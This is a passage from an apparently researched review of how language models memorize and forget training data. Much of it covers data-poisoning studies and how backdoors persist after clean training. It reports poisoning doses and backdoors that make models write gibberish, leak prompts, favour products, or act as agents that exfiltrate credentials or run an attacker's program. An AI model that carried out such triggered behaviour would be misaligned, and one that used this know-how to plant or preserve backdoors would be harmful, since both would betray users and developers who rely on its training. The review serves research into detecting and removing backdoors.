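The Outlandish experiments gave each false fact a large influence on training. In a batch of two, the false fact supplied half the data for its training step. The largest batch size tested was 32, with a one-billion-parameter model. Ten presentations in batches of two add up to the equivalent of five full batches. A document seen once in OLMo 2's mid-training, which had only a slight effect on likelihoods, filled one of 512 places in its batch. The ten presentations therefore had 2,560 times the weight of that document, counting only shares of a batch and ignoring differences in learning rate and in how the training algorithm rescales gradients.

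When Chang and colleagues reduced the batch size from 2,048 to 128, training on new facts raised their likelihood more at first, but the gain tended to fade faster. The estimated amount of further text needed to remove the gain completely fell by a factor of dozens, partly because the same amount of text takes 16 times as many steps at the smaller batch size. Much of the extra gain from the smaller batch may therefore be gone after long training.

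Chang and colleagues also inserted some facts only once, at the full batch size. The likelihood of these facts rose immediately after the model trained on them and then declined. But these facts were plausible, and absurd ones might have lasted longer. The evidence that absurd facts survive 10,000 steps comes from models that saw each one at least ten times in very small batches.

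## Texts that fade and traces that remain

Different tests can give different results on whether a model has forgotten something, as questions and likelihood measurements did for the invented facts used by O'Neill and colleagues. Similarly, a model may stop reproducing a text word for word but still assign it a slightly raised likelihood, and later training on other text can make the model reproduce it again.

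### Email addresses that disappear and return

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) tracked personal email addresses through fine-tuning. They took the addresses from a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron and inserted each one once into a set of Wikipedia passages. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and saved a checkpoint after every 10% of training. At each checkpoint, they gave the model 25,000 short prompts from unrelated web pages and counted an address as extracted if it appeared in the output. Before fine-tuning, the same prompts had produced none of the addresses.

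The researchers classify addresses by when they can be extracted. In immediate memorization, an address can be extracted at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. It counts as retained if it can still be extracted at the next checkpoint, and as forgotten if it cannot. In assisted memorization, extraction fails at first but succeeds at a later checkpoint.

Assisted memorization accounted for up to a third of all memorization, and late in training it was about three times as common as immediate memorization. It was less prominent in smaller GPT-2 models. Forgetting continued throughout the runs, at these average rates:

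| Model and training text | Forgotten after immediate memorization | Forgotten after assisted memorization |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, Wikipedia | 12.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, legal text | 16.1% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 2B, Wikipedia | 18.1% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, Wikipedia | 14.5% | 16.7% |

Borkar and colleagues see no notable difference between the two columns, although the rate for assisted memorization is higher in every row.

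A forgotten address can become extractable again because extraction has a sharp threshold. In these tests, the model always wrote its most likely next token, so extraction failed if just one of an address's tokens ranked second. Later training text that contains the same first name or company domain can raise that token to first place. This happened to some forgotten addresses when new training text shared short runs of tokens with them.

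The researchers tested whether four of the assisted addresses would have surfaced anyway by retraining the model on fresh data from the point where it had first seen each one. Over seven trials per address, extraction succeeded in 35.7% of cases. They then kept the later data but removed any text that contained the names in an assisted address, and 167 of 177 such addresses (94%) could no longer be extracted. Fresh data alone had prevented extraction in about 64% of trials, however, so the removed text may explain less than the 94% suggests.

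A comparison of addresses with the same first name also points to overlap. A statistical classifier using simple counts of shared tokens and names predicted which addresses would surface, and 94% of the ones it picked did. The best predictor by far was the number of adjacent token pairs an address shared with the most recent training text.

It is less certain how much of this depends on the original exposure. The models also wrote plausible addresses that were not in the training data, so they could evidently assemble one from common parts. Comparison with a model trained on the same later text, but never on the address, would show how much the exposure contributes. Some of the results also cover three passes through the data, in which the model would have seen each address again.

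Even when a model is retrained from scratch, the other addresses in its data affect whether a given address can be extracted. With ten times as many addresses in the data, up to 7.5 times as many of the original ones became extractable. When the researchers deleted every extracted address and retrained, the model produced new ones, and it took four rounds of deletion before the same prompts produced none. The first model had already predicted these new addresses better than those that were never extracted, which suggests that they had been just below the threshold for extraction.

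Small changes to the test can therefore have a large effect on the result. When the model picked at random from its 40 most likely tokens instead of always taking the most likely one, the researchers extracted up to 800 times as many addresses. Hardware may also affect the result. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) took sequences from an existing list of texts that Pythia models had memorized, meaning that a model given the first 32 tokens would write the next 32 exactly. They could not reproduce the exact match for 10 to 20% of the sequences, though the models got only a small fraction of the tokens wrong. They suspect that tiny numerical differences between computer systems are the cause.

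### A record of training order

Likelihoods can reveal much fainter effects, especially when researchers combine them across many texts. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used likelihoods to test whether one model derives from another. The test relies on models' tendency to assign higher likelihoods to texts that appeared later in their training.

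The original developer takes a sample of training texts and notes the step tᵢ at which the model saw each text xᵢ. They then compute

r = ρ(log μ(xᵢ) − log μ₀(xᵢ), tᵢ)

where μ is the model under suspicion, μ₀ is an unrelated reference model, and ρ is the rank correlation over all the texts. The reference model controls for each text's difficulty, as the twin did in the OLMo 2 experiment. If r is clearly above zero, the suspect model favours the texts that came later in the developer's run.

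The test's false-positive rate is exact because developers normally shuffle their training data. Before the run, every order of the texts was equally likely. If the suspect model has no connection to the run, the real order should fit its likelihoods no better than any other shuffle. The developer can therefore shuffle the order m times, recompute the correlation each time, and calculate

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real order) / (m + 1)

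With 999 shuffles, an unrelated model has exactly a 1% chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less. This requires no assumptions about the texts, and holds even if the suspect model trained on all of them, as long as its training order was independent. In practice, Kuditipudi and colleagues use the known distribution of the rank correlation, so they can compute very small p-values without an enormous number of shuffles.

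They applied the test to more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo. The fine-tuning included supervised training, preference training and averaging the weights of several models. The order of the original pretraining data was still detectable, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases. Four of the exceptions were Pythia derivatives of the smallest size tested. In three of those four, fine-tuning had raised the loss on pretraining text from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6, so the models had lost much of their general ability too.

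A model can retain traces of the order of its training data through a long period of further training. In a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the order of the data from the first 70,000 steps was still detectable after 70,000 more (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶). A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model still showed the order of its first pass through the data after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens. The test also suggested that one public Pythia model, which researchers often use to study training, is mislabeled, because its likelihoods matched the order of a different version of the data from the one its documentation lists.

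With enough texts, even a small effect per text can produce a tiny p-value. For small correlations, the p-value depends on roughly r√N, where r is the correlation and N is the number of texts. The Pythia result's p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶ corresponds to r√N ≈ 17. With 40,000 texts, √N is 200, so the correlation was only about 0.09, and training order explained less than 1% of the variation in rank. Of two texts picked at random, the one the model saw later would have the higher adjusted likelihood only about 53% of the time. Across all their base models, Kuditipudi and colleagues found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1. The order is detectable because differences between individual texts average out over many thousands of them, as they did for collections of documents in OLMo 2.

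The correlation also measures only the difference between earlier and later texts. A test of training order might therefore show little correlation in OLMo 2's mid-training, where early and late documents left traces of about equal strength.

Training order is much harder to detect in the text a model writes than in its likelihoods. The researchers counted how often the output of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model repeated runs of up to eight tokens from each of its first 100,000 training steps. With 19.2 million tokens of output from the checkpoint at step 100,000, the median p-value was 0.0003. By the end of training, 43,000 steps later, it had risen to 0.29, too high to count as evidence of training order, although the model's likelihoods still clearly reflected that order.

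### Why some texts need repetition

Eichin and colleagues investigate why a model memorizes some texts after a few exposures and others only after many. They call a memorized text "recited" if it occurs more than five times in the training data and "recollected" if it occurs five times or fewer. They chose 32 texts of each kind, plus two control groups of 32 texts each that occur equally often but that the finished model cannot reproduce.

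For each text, they calculated how a training step changes the loss. If the step subtracts u from the weights, the change is

change in loss = −‖Φ‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ, u)

where Φ is the gradient of the loss on the text, averaged along the step. The first factor is the text's sensitivity to changes in the weights, and the second is the size of the step. The cosine is the alignment between the two directions. Positive alignment means that the step makes the text more likely, negative alignment means that it makes the text less likely, and zero means no effect. The researchers calculated this separately for the part of the step that comes from the text itself and the part that comes from other data.

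In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, a step on a recited text had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with that text, compared with about 0.25 for recollected texts and 0.18 for the control groups. A single exposure therefore moves the weights in a more useful direction for texts that the model eventually memorizes.

From step 256 until the end of training, the alignment between other data and recited texts was negative and kept falling, while for recollected texts it stayed around zero. Weight decay showed a similar pattern. Eichin and colleagues conclude that other training continually overwrites recited texts, so the model needs repeated exposures to restore them. A few exposures are enough for recollected texts, because they occupy directions that other data rarely disturb. This agrees with the approximation of Wang and colleagues, in which later examples erode an earlier example's effect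 mainly when their gradients overlap.

The repetition may also have caused the opposition from other data. In the simple model of Gao and colleagues, the more strongly a network has learned a pattern, the more of it the network loses between exposures. This could explain why other data did not work against the repeated texts in the control group, which the trained model had never learned well enough to reproduce.

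Recollected texts are, by definition, the rare texts that remained memorized, and the rare texts that did not are in the control group, so these results don't show that rare texts are generally forgotten less. Other data had almost no effect on either group, so the recollected texts differed mainly in how well their own exposures reinforced them. The measurements are also approximate, because the researchers simulated exposures at saved checkpoints and had to leave out or estimate the running averages that the training algorithm uses.

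Most of the overwriting happened in the model's lower layers, and it was weaker in larger models, which may be one reason they forget less. In models of up to one billion parameters, disabling a single attention head (a component that lets the model draw on earlier parts of the text) stopped them from reproducing memorized text. Many texts seem to depend on the same mechanism for recall. If later training damaged that mechanism, those texts could all appear forgotten at once, even if their separate traces remained.

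Forgetting can also slow down as a model memorizes more. Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, trained models on 16 or 32 strings of random letters, one after another, with 50 repetitions of each. The models forgot earlier strings as they learned new ones, but they forgot later strings more slowly. They also learned later strings faster. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model needed 29 repetitions to reach 99% accuracy on its first string, but only 8 on a new string after it had memorized 15 others.

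The improvement came after the model had learned which letters to expect, so it wasn't just from learning the alphabet. Speicher and colleagues have no explanation for it. Perhaps the model develops a general method for memorizing such strings, and later strings disturb that method less. However, nothing in ordinary training resembles 50 consecutive repetitions of a random string, and memorizing one on its own could make the model worse at predicting normal text.

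### Recovering what seems forgotten

If a model reproduces a text again after a small change that contains no information about that text, the information must still have been in the weights. In *Uncovering Latent Memories*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2024) found that some sequences a model did not appear to have memorized after first seeing them surfaced later in training, even though the model never saw them again. According to Borkar and colleagues, Duan and colleagues uncover these "latent memories" by adding random noise to the weights.

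Random noise might lift the right tokens over the threshold for extraction by chance, though it cannot supply the missing text. Trying many noisy copies of a model gives more chances of success, so a fair test would try just as many on texts that the model never saw. Duan and colleagues also propose a diagnostic based on the loss on each sequence, which can show that a text is still unusually likely even when the model does not write it.

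Brief retraining on the forgotten material can also show whether something remains. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on passages in either English or French and then fine-tuned it only on English. The model had almost stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representations of French sentences deteriorated only after about step 100. The model recovered French immediately when the researchers put it back into the training data between these two points, but relearned it much more slowly after the representations had deteriorated. An experiment with English and Turkish, which have less in common, gave similar results.

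To study the cause, researchers used an artificial language in which each symbol could expand in six ways, and they removed three of the six from the fine-tuning data. The model soon stopped using the removed expansions, but for orders of magnitude more steps it could still interpret them when they appeared earlier in a sequence.

The two kinds of forgetting also depended differently on the learning rate, η. When the model is learning to stop using the deleted expansions, every batch moves the weights in roughly the same direction, away from those expansions. The training algorithm, Adam, takes steps of about size η, so after t steps the weights have moved a distance proportional to ηt. When the model is losing the ability to interpret the expansions, the steps point in random directions and mostly cancel out, so the distance grows only as η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given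 distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. At a tenth of the learning rate, the model would take ten times as many steps to stop using the deleted expansions but a hundred times as many to lose the ability to interpret them. The measured times at three learning rates followed this pattern.

Weight decay could speed up the loss of the representations, while a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented it. Neither changed how quickly the model stopped using the deleted expansions.

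Researchers have also applied the retraining test to speech models. *Lost but not erased* measures how many steps a model needs to relearn its first language after training on another. It also swaps groups of the model's layers with those of a model trained only on the second language, to try to locate the part of the network that makes relearning faster.

These experiments concern whole languages or sets of grammar rules, which the models saw throughout their early training. A text seen once leaves a far weaker trace, which random movement of the weights might erase sooner. Retraining on a single text is also harder to interpret, because a model can learn a new text from a few exposures. Retraining would show that a trace remained only if the model learned the text faster than an otherwise identical model that had never seen it.

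## Poisoned documents followed by clean training and fine-tuning

The effect of a single document is usually so faint that researchers need to compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without that document to find it. Backdoors are easier to track. A model that never trained on the poisoned text would almost never produce gibberish after a particular nonsense word, so if a model does, the poisoned text is very likely the cause. Researchers can therefore track the attack success rate, the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the backdoor behaviour.

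Two large experiments seem to give conflicting results about what happens to this rate after the poisoning stops. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that clean training gradually weakens a backdoor and that fine-tuning can almost remove it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that most of its attacks survived the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. Much of the difference comes from what the later training contained.

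### A near-constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Models got about 20 tokens of data per parameter, so larger models got more data, and the two smallest sizes also had runs with half and double that amount. The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data, and ran every combination of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents with three random seeds. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text by more than 50.

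With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The outcome was almost the same even though these percentages differ by a factor of more than 20, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

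This result is about planting a backdoor rather than how long one lasts, because the poisoned documents were spread over the whole run and on average only about 0.4% of training remained after the last of the 250. It does limit how quickly each document's effect can fade. The 13B model was trained on a poisoned document about once every billion tokens, and the 600M model about once every 48 million. If each document's effect disappeared completely within a few hundred million tokens, the effects could not have added up in the larger model. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset some of the fading, but results were also similar when the usual amount of data was halved or doubled at a fixed model size.

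Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present, with between 1,000 and 100,000 training examples. They summarise the results with the formula

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of examples in total and β the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in 1,000, or 34 in 100,000. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit equally well within this range. The learning rate made a much larger difference. When they planted a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

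The number of poisoned examples needed is not constant in every setting, though. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to answer someone called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples and a batch size of 128, 500 poisoned examples were enough and 400 were not. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean examples weakened the effect once batches averaged less than one poisoned example each. With 1,500, each run's highest rate of answering Michael in German stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. The minimum number of poisoned examples also seemed to depend on batch size.

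Forgetting between exposures, as in the simple model of Gao and colleagues, could explain this. Clean data lengthens the gaps between poisoned examples, leaving more time for forgetting. That may matter little when the dose is well above the minimum, but it could make the attack fail when the dose is barely enough.

### How a backdoor fades under clean training

To measure persistence directly, Souly and colleagues took the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from halfway through its pretraining and used poisoned data to train it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the attack succeeded almost every time, they stopped the poisoning and continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens.

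The backdoor weakened slowly. Souly and colleagues tried three ways of spreading the poison, which differed in how often a poisoned batch appeared and how much of it was poisoned. All three backdoors started with a success rate near 100% but declined at different rates. One dropped sooner than another but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which method makes the backdoor last longest, because they have only three cases, but they suggest that persistence may not be a single quantity.

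Crossing curves are less strange given how a success rate behaves near 100%. Suppose we measure the strength of two backdoors in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Backdoor A starts at 4 and loses 1 per thousand clean training steps, while B starts at 8 and loses 3.

| Clean steps | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 99% |
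| 2,000 | 88% | 88% |
| 3,000 | 73% | 27% |

At the start, the two backdoors have almost the same success rate, because the rate cannot rise above 100% however firmly the model has learned the behaviour. The model has learned B more firmly, but B weakens faster. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why two backdoors with the same success rate at the end of poisoning can fade differently during later training.

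In a second test, the researchers trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches at step 142,000 of its 143,000 steps, then finished the run on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, much as the likelihood of new facts did in Chang and colleagues' experiments. At first the model also switched language after phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training corrected these mistaken responses quickly but weakened the response to the real trigger slowly, so the backdoor became harder to discover by accident. The run used the lowest learning rate of Pythia's schedule, which by itself would slow forgetting, and the clean stretch was less than 1% of pretraining.

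A backdoor in a model that controls a robot arm weakened at a similarly uneven pace. According to *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), the attack succeeded in 86.4% of trials before any clean fine-tuning, 77.4% after 1,000 clean steps and 73.4% after 5,000. It kept 85% of its original success rate, and that rate fell more than twice as much in the first 1,000 steps as in the next 4,000. The robot's success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2% by the end, so part of the later decline may be a general loss of skill.

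### Fine-tuning against the behaviour

Clean pretraining text is mostly unrelated to a language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues also tried fine-tuning that directly opposes the behaviour. German answers stood in for harmful ones in this experiment, so their simulated safety training taught the models to answer German questions in English. None of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger.

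Training on the new examples quickly weakened the backdoor. In GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had learned the backdoor from 90 or 180 poisoned examples, 100 of the new examples cut its success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 250 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 cut the rate almost to zero. Fine-tuning Pythia on the Alpaca instructions first made no difference.

The models learned from this data to avoid writing German, and this carried over to prompts with the trigger. They could not have learned to ignore the trigger itself, because the data did not contain it. A developer can therefore suppress a backdoor without knowing what sets it off, but needs some idea of the behaviour to train against.

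It is harder to tell whether the link between trigger and behaviour also disappeared. A suppressed backdoor might return if later training restored the model's German, much as French could return immediately in Luo and colleagues' experiments. Testing this would require more training on ordinary German text, with a never-poisoned model for comparison.

### Attacks that survived SFT and DPO

Zhang and colleagues asked whether poison in the pretraining data would still affect the finished chatbot. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using the design of the original OLMo. They then applied SFT and DPO, with one data set of helpful conversations and another of safe responses. There were four attacks, which they tested in separate models:

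- The gibberish attack made the model write nonsense after a trigger.
- The extraction attack made it repeat its prompt after a trigger, which could expose private instructions.
- The jailbreaking attack was meant to make it comply with harmful requests after a trigger.
- The belief attack had no trigger, and made the model favour one product over another or get a factual comparison wrong.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, every attack except jailbreaking measurably persisted. The gibberish attack was by far the strongest, succeeding on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger even after both stages of fine-tuning. It was about as effective at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still persisted at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens.

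"Measurably persisted" is a weak standard, since it requires only some difference from an unpoisoned model after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues could not measure the success of most attacks before fine-tuning, because those attacks needed a model that can hold a conversation. Their results therefore show how strong the effects were after fine-tuning, but not how much fine-tuning had weakened them.

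According to the version of the paper published in 2025, the jailbreaking backdoor failed because the models had never properly learned it. Even before any safety training, they could not reliably produce a coherent answer to a harmful request. The first version (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) had instead said that safety fine-tuning overwrites the backdoor. The failure is evidence of how hard this backdoor is to plant in a small, briefly trained model, but it doesn't show whether SFT and DPO would remove it.

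The two research groups agree quite well on how much poisoned text it takes to make a model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues failed with 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens, and succeeded with 420,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues had no clear success with 100,000 tokens but succeeded with 1 million. The number of documents is harder to compare because Zhang and colleagues' documents imitated short chats, so 1 million tokens probably made up thousands of them.

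### What the later training contained

Neither study included the trigger in its later training, though some of that training opposed the backdoor behaviour. The amount of later training varied widely.

| Study and model | Later training | Opposes the behaviour? | Steps | Learning rate | Backdoor afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia 6.9B | Ordinary pretraining text | Hardly | 1,700 or more | Close to that of pretraining | Slow decline |
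| Souly and colleagues, Pythia 6.9B | German questions, English answers | Yes | 250 | 0.00001 | Near zero |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | German questions, English answers | Yes | About 100 | Not public | Below 30% |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless instructions | Hardly | About 3,100 | 0.00005 | Near zero |
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish attack | SFT and DPO on conversations | Hardly | Not reported | Not reported | Up to 100% |

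Ordinary English text does little to train a poisoned model out of producing gibberish or switching to German, even though the text itself does neither. The size of a gradient depends on how wrong the model's predictions are, and without the trigger, a poisoned model already writes coherent English. By contrast, a model being trained to answer German questions in English initially predicts German answers, so each example produces a large gradient away from German.

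The difference in fine-tuning data explains most of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues used conversations that provided little training signal to change the model's response to the trigger, while the simulated safety training of Souly and colleagues targeted that response directly. It is less convincing that the poison persisted for Zhang and colleagues because they used more of it. Counting whole sequences, five fully poisoned Pythia batches contain about 10 million tokens, ten times as many as the smallest dose that persisted for Zhang and colleagues. The timing also differed, since the Pythia poison came in one short burst and Zhang and colleagues spread theirs over all of pretraining.

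The Llama experiment doesn't fit this explanation. The researchers put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with harmless instructions that didn't contain the trigger. After 100,000 of these, the success rate was near zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. So a backdoor can disappear under training unrelated to it. (The paper gives the length as 32,000 steps, but at its batch size of 32, 100,000 examples make about 3,100 steps.)

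Fine-tuning on the harmless data probably changed much else in the model too. The learning rate was five times that of Pythia's simulated safety training. In a related run on only 1,000 examples, none of them poisoned, Llama's accuracy on an easy science test fell from 95% to 50%, partly because it stopped answering with the letter of the right option. Fine-tuning this disruptive might remove a backdoor as a side effect.

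The order of the examples mattered in another way. Twenty poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning created a backdoor that partly survived to the end, but twenty placed after the clean examples created none. Souly and colleagues cannot explain the difference, but they suspect that the clean fine-tuning moved the weights to a place where the behaviour is harder to learn.

The Llama result also makes it more important that the study by Zhang and colleagues doesn't give the number of steps or the learning rate. Without them, readers can't tell whether the gibberish backdoor was exceptionally durable or the fine-tuning changed the model only slightly.

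### Why an unused trigger can survive

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse how one clean training step affects a backdoor. The effect depends on how the step aligns with the direction that would strengthen the backdoor, as with the memorized texts that Eichin and colleagues studied. Clean text without the trigger gives no direct signal about what should follow the trigger, so the alignment may be close to zero. The approximation of Wang and colleagues suggests the same.

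However, an overlap close to zero can still have a large effect over many steps. If each clean step raises the loss on the backdoor response by just 0.001 nats, the probability of that response falls to 78% of its original value after 250 steps and to 5% after 3,000. A weak overlap could therefore go unnoticed in a short fine-tuning run and still remove the backdoor in a long one, which may be what happened to Llama.

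Zhan and colleagues compared versions of a model that differed mainly in one property, and found that a backdoor was more likely to survive clean SFT if it was stronger to begin with or if clean gradients opposed it less. The advantage of initial strength makes sense because the same drop in log-odds lowers the success rate less when that rate starts near 100%. If two backdoors each lose 3 in log-odds, one that starts at 7 still succeeds 98% of the time, while one that starts at 2 falls from 88% to 27%.

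Evidence from inside a model also suggests that triggers can work through separate channels. *Gaperon* (2025) presents a family of English and French language models whose pretraining data deliberately includes harmless triggers for others to study. One trigger switches the output to French and another switches it to German, with 25,600 poisoned samples for each. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter version. The model combines the trigger's words into a signal in the first 10 to 20% of its layers. The signal then travels in directions that the model's normal processing of language identity does not interfere with, and simple classifiers that read the model's internal state still label the text as English well into the later layers.

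If ordinary text rarely uses these directions, training on it should have little effect on them. This is an inference, because the study examined how a finished model processes the trigger, not how the signal changes with further training.

This separation can also make a backdoor fragile. In distillation, a new "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher". *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that conventional backdoors in image classifiers worked almost perfectly in the teacher but almost vanished in students that learned from its outputs on clean images. The student starts with its own weights, and clean images hardly ever activate the part of the teacher that responds to the trigger, so the student has little of the backdoor to copy. Fine-tuning instead starts from the backdoored model's weights, so an unused backdoor can remain in them.

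*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* attributes the persistence of its robot backdoor partly to the backdoor sharing weights with normal behaviour, which leaves no separate component to delete. This is compatible with the explanation based on separation, because two behaviours can use the same weights but depend on different directions of change in them. Those separate directions make the backdoor hard to train away by accident.

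### Reinforcement learning and AI agents

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) popularized the idea that backdoors survive safety training. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned language models to behave badly on certain cues, and the backdoors remained after SFT and reinforcement learning, especially in larger models. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, these backdoors came from a separate fine-tuning stage with large amounts of malicious data. The study shows that a thoroughly trained backdoor can last, but not whether a few poisoned documents among billions can have the same effect.

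In 2026, researchers tracked backdoors through the training of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned three coding models to send out a file of passwords and keys whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained the models on clean programming tasks for 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning and 150 subsequent steps of reinforcement learning.

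| Model | Before clean training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed at least four fifths of the effect, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. In a variant of the test with the trigger near the start of the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. But each figure comes from only 100 prompts, so a difference of six prompts is weak evidence of a real increase.

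In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead planted a backdoor during pretraining. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents with clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's program. A rare string of symbols triggered one version, and file paths containing a certain company's name triggered another. The table gives the results for the 4B model and the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. An attack counts as successful if the command appears in at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt.

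| Trigger | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Unpoisoned models never produced the command, so the poison must be responsible for all of these successes. The large rise after SFT came from the model learning the chat format of the test prompts and how to act as an agent, not from clean data strengthening the backdoor. The effect of the poison was already in the weights, but it could not show up in behaviour until the model had these skills. The rate after pretraining is therefore useless as a baseline for measuring retention. Measured from the end of SFT, the success rate of the file-path backdoor did not fall, and the rare string kept about 80% of its success rate.

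The rare string did much worse than the file path, even though clean data should disturb it least. Most of the gap was already there after SFT. The tests also differed in difficulty, because the file path was part of the user's own request, while the rare string was in a passage attached to an unrelated task. Results for the rare string also varied with the random seed, from 3.8% to 20.0% at the end of training.

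SFT involved far more training than DPO. Based on the settings that Hu and colleagues list, SFT took roughly 11,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.00004, and DPO took about 220 steps with a peak of 0.000001. Judging by the sum of the learning rates over all steps, SFT could move the weights around two thousand times as far as DPO could. DPO's failure to remove the backdoor is therefore not very surprising, and it is weak evidence about preference training in general.

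*Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes a case in which DPO weakened a poisoned model. Two passes over 10,000 examples of mathematical reasoning lowered the attack's success rate, but it stayed above 50%, and the model's scores on useful tasks also fell. The researchers think the new examples conflicted with the style of reasoning the model had learned from the poisoned data, which contained both the attack and some real skill.

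Reinforcement learning can also miss a backdoor because, if the trigger is absent from the practice tasks, the model never produces the malicious command and is never penalised for it. The reinforcement learning in these studies was also short, with 150 steps in one and around 60 batches of tasks in the other. A much longer run could still erode a backdoor through the same small overlaps that accumulate in SFT.

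The required dose appears to depend heavily on the behaviour. Hu and colleagues also tried a smaller dose of 2,500 poisoned documents. These contained 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that reliably planted gibberish for Souly and colleagues. After the full training process, the agent produced the malicious command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare string, in a single run with 32 attempts per prompt. Writing gibberish is easier to learn than issuing one exact command in an unfamiliar setting, and Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish models without any fine-tuning. So 250 documents is not a general threshold for backdoors.

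The effect of model size is also inconsistent across studies. For the file-path trigger, the final success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and 92.7% in the larger ones. Zhan and colleagues found no such trend, and their 30B model kept less of its backdoor than their 7B model. Hu and colleagues planted the backdoor during pretraining, while Zhan and colleagues planted it by fine-tuning finished models. Larger models may therefore be better at learning rare associations from scattered documents without being better at keeping them.

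Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues scattered their poison throughout pretraining, so the models kept encountering it until shortly before fine-tuning. An attacker's page might instead appear only in the first tenth of a run of several trillion tokens, and its effect would have to last through trillions of tokens of other text. The language-switching backdoor in Pythia was already weakening after a few billion tokens. Many developers also add a mid-training stage, and Hu and colleagues note that its effect on poison is unknown.

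## Loss spikes and the batches blamed for them

In a loss spike, the training loss, which normally falls slowly, jumps within a few steps and then either recovers or stays high. The jump is obvious at once, whereas a backdoor can go unnoticed until someone types its trigger. Engineers often suspect the batch on which the jump began. If they are right, one batch can disrupt a model far more than a planted document or a false fact, at least for a while, and some of the effect might be permanent.

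The best-known spikes occurred during the training of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model from 2022. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on changing the batch size during training, PaLM's loss spiked about 20 times. The engineers dealt with the spikes by returning to a checkpoint from roughly 100 steps before each spike and skipping some of the data that came next.

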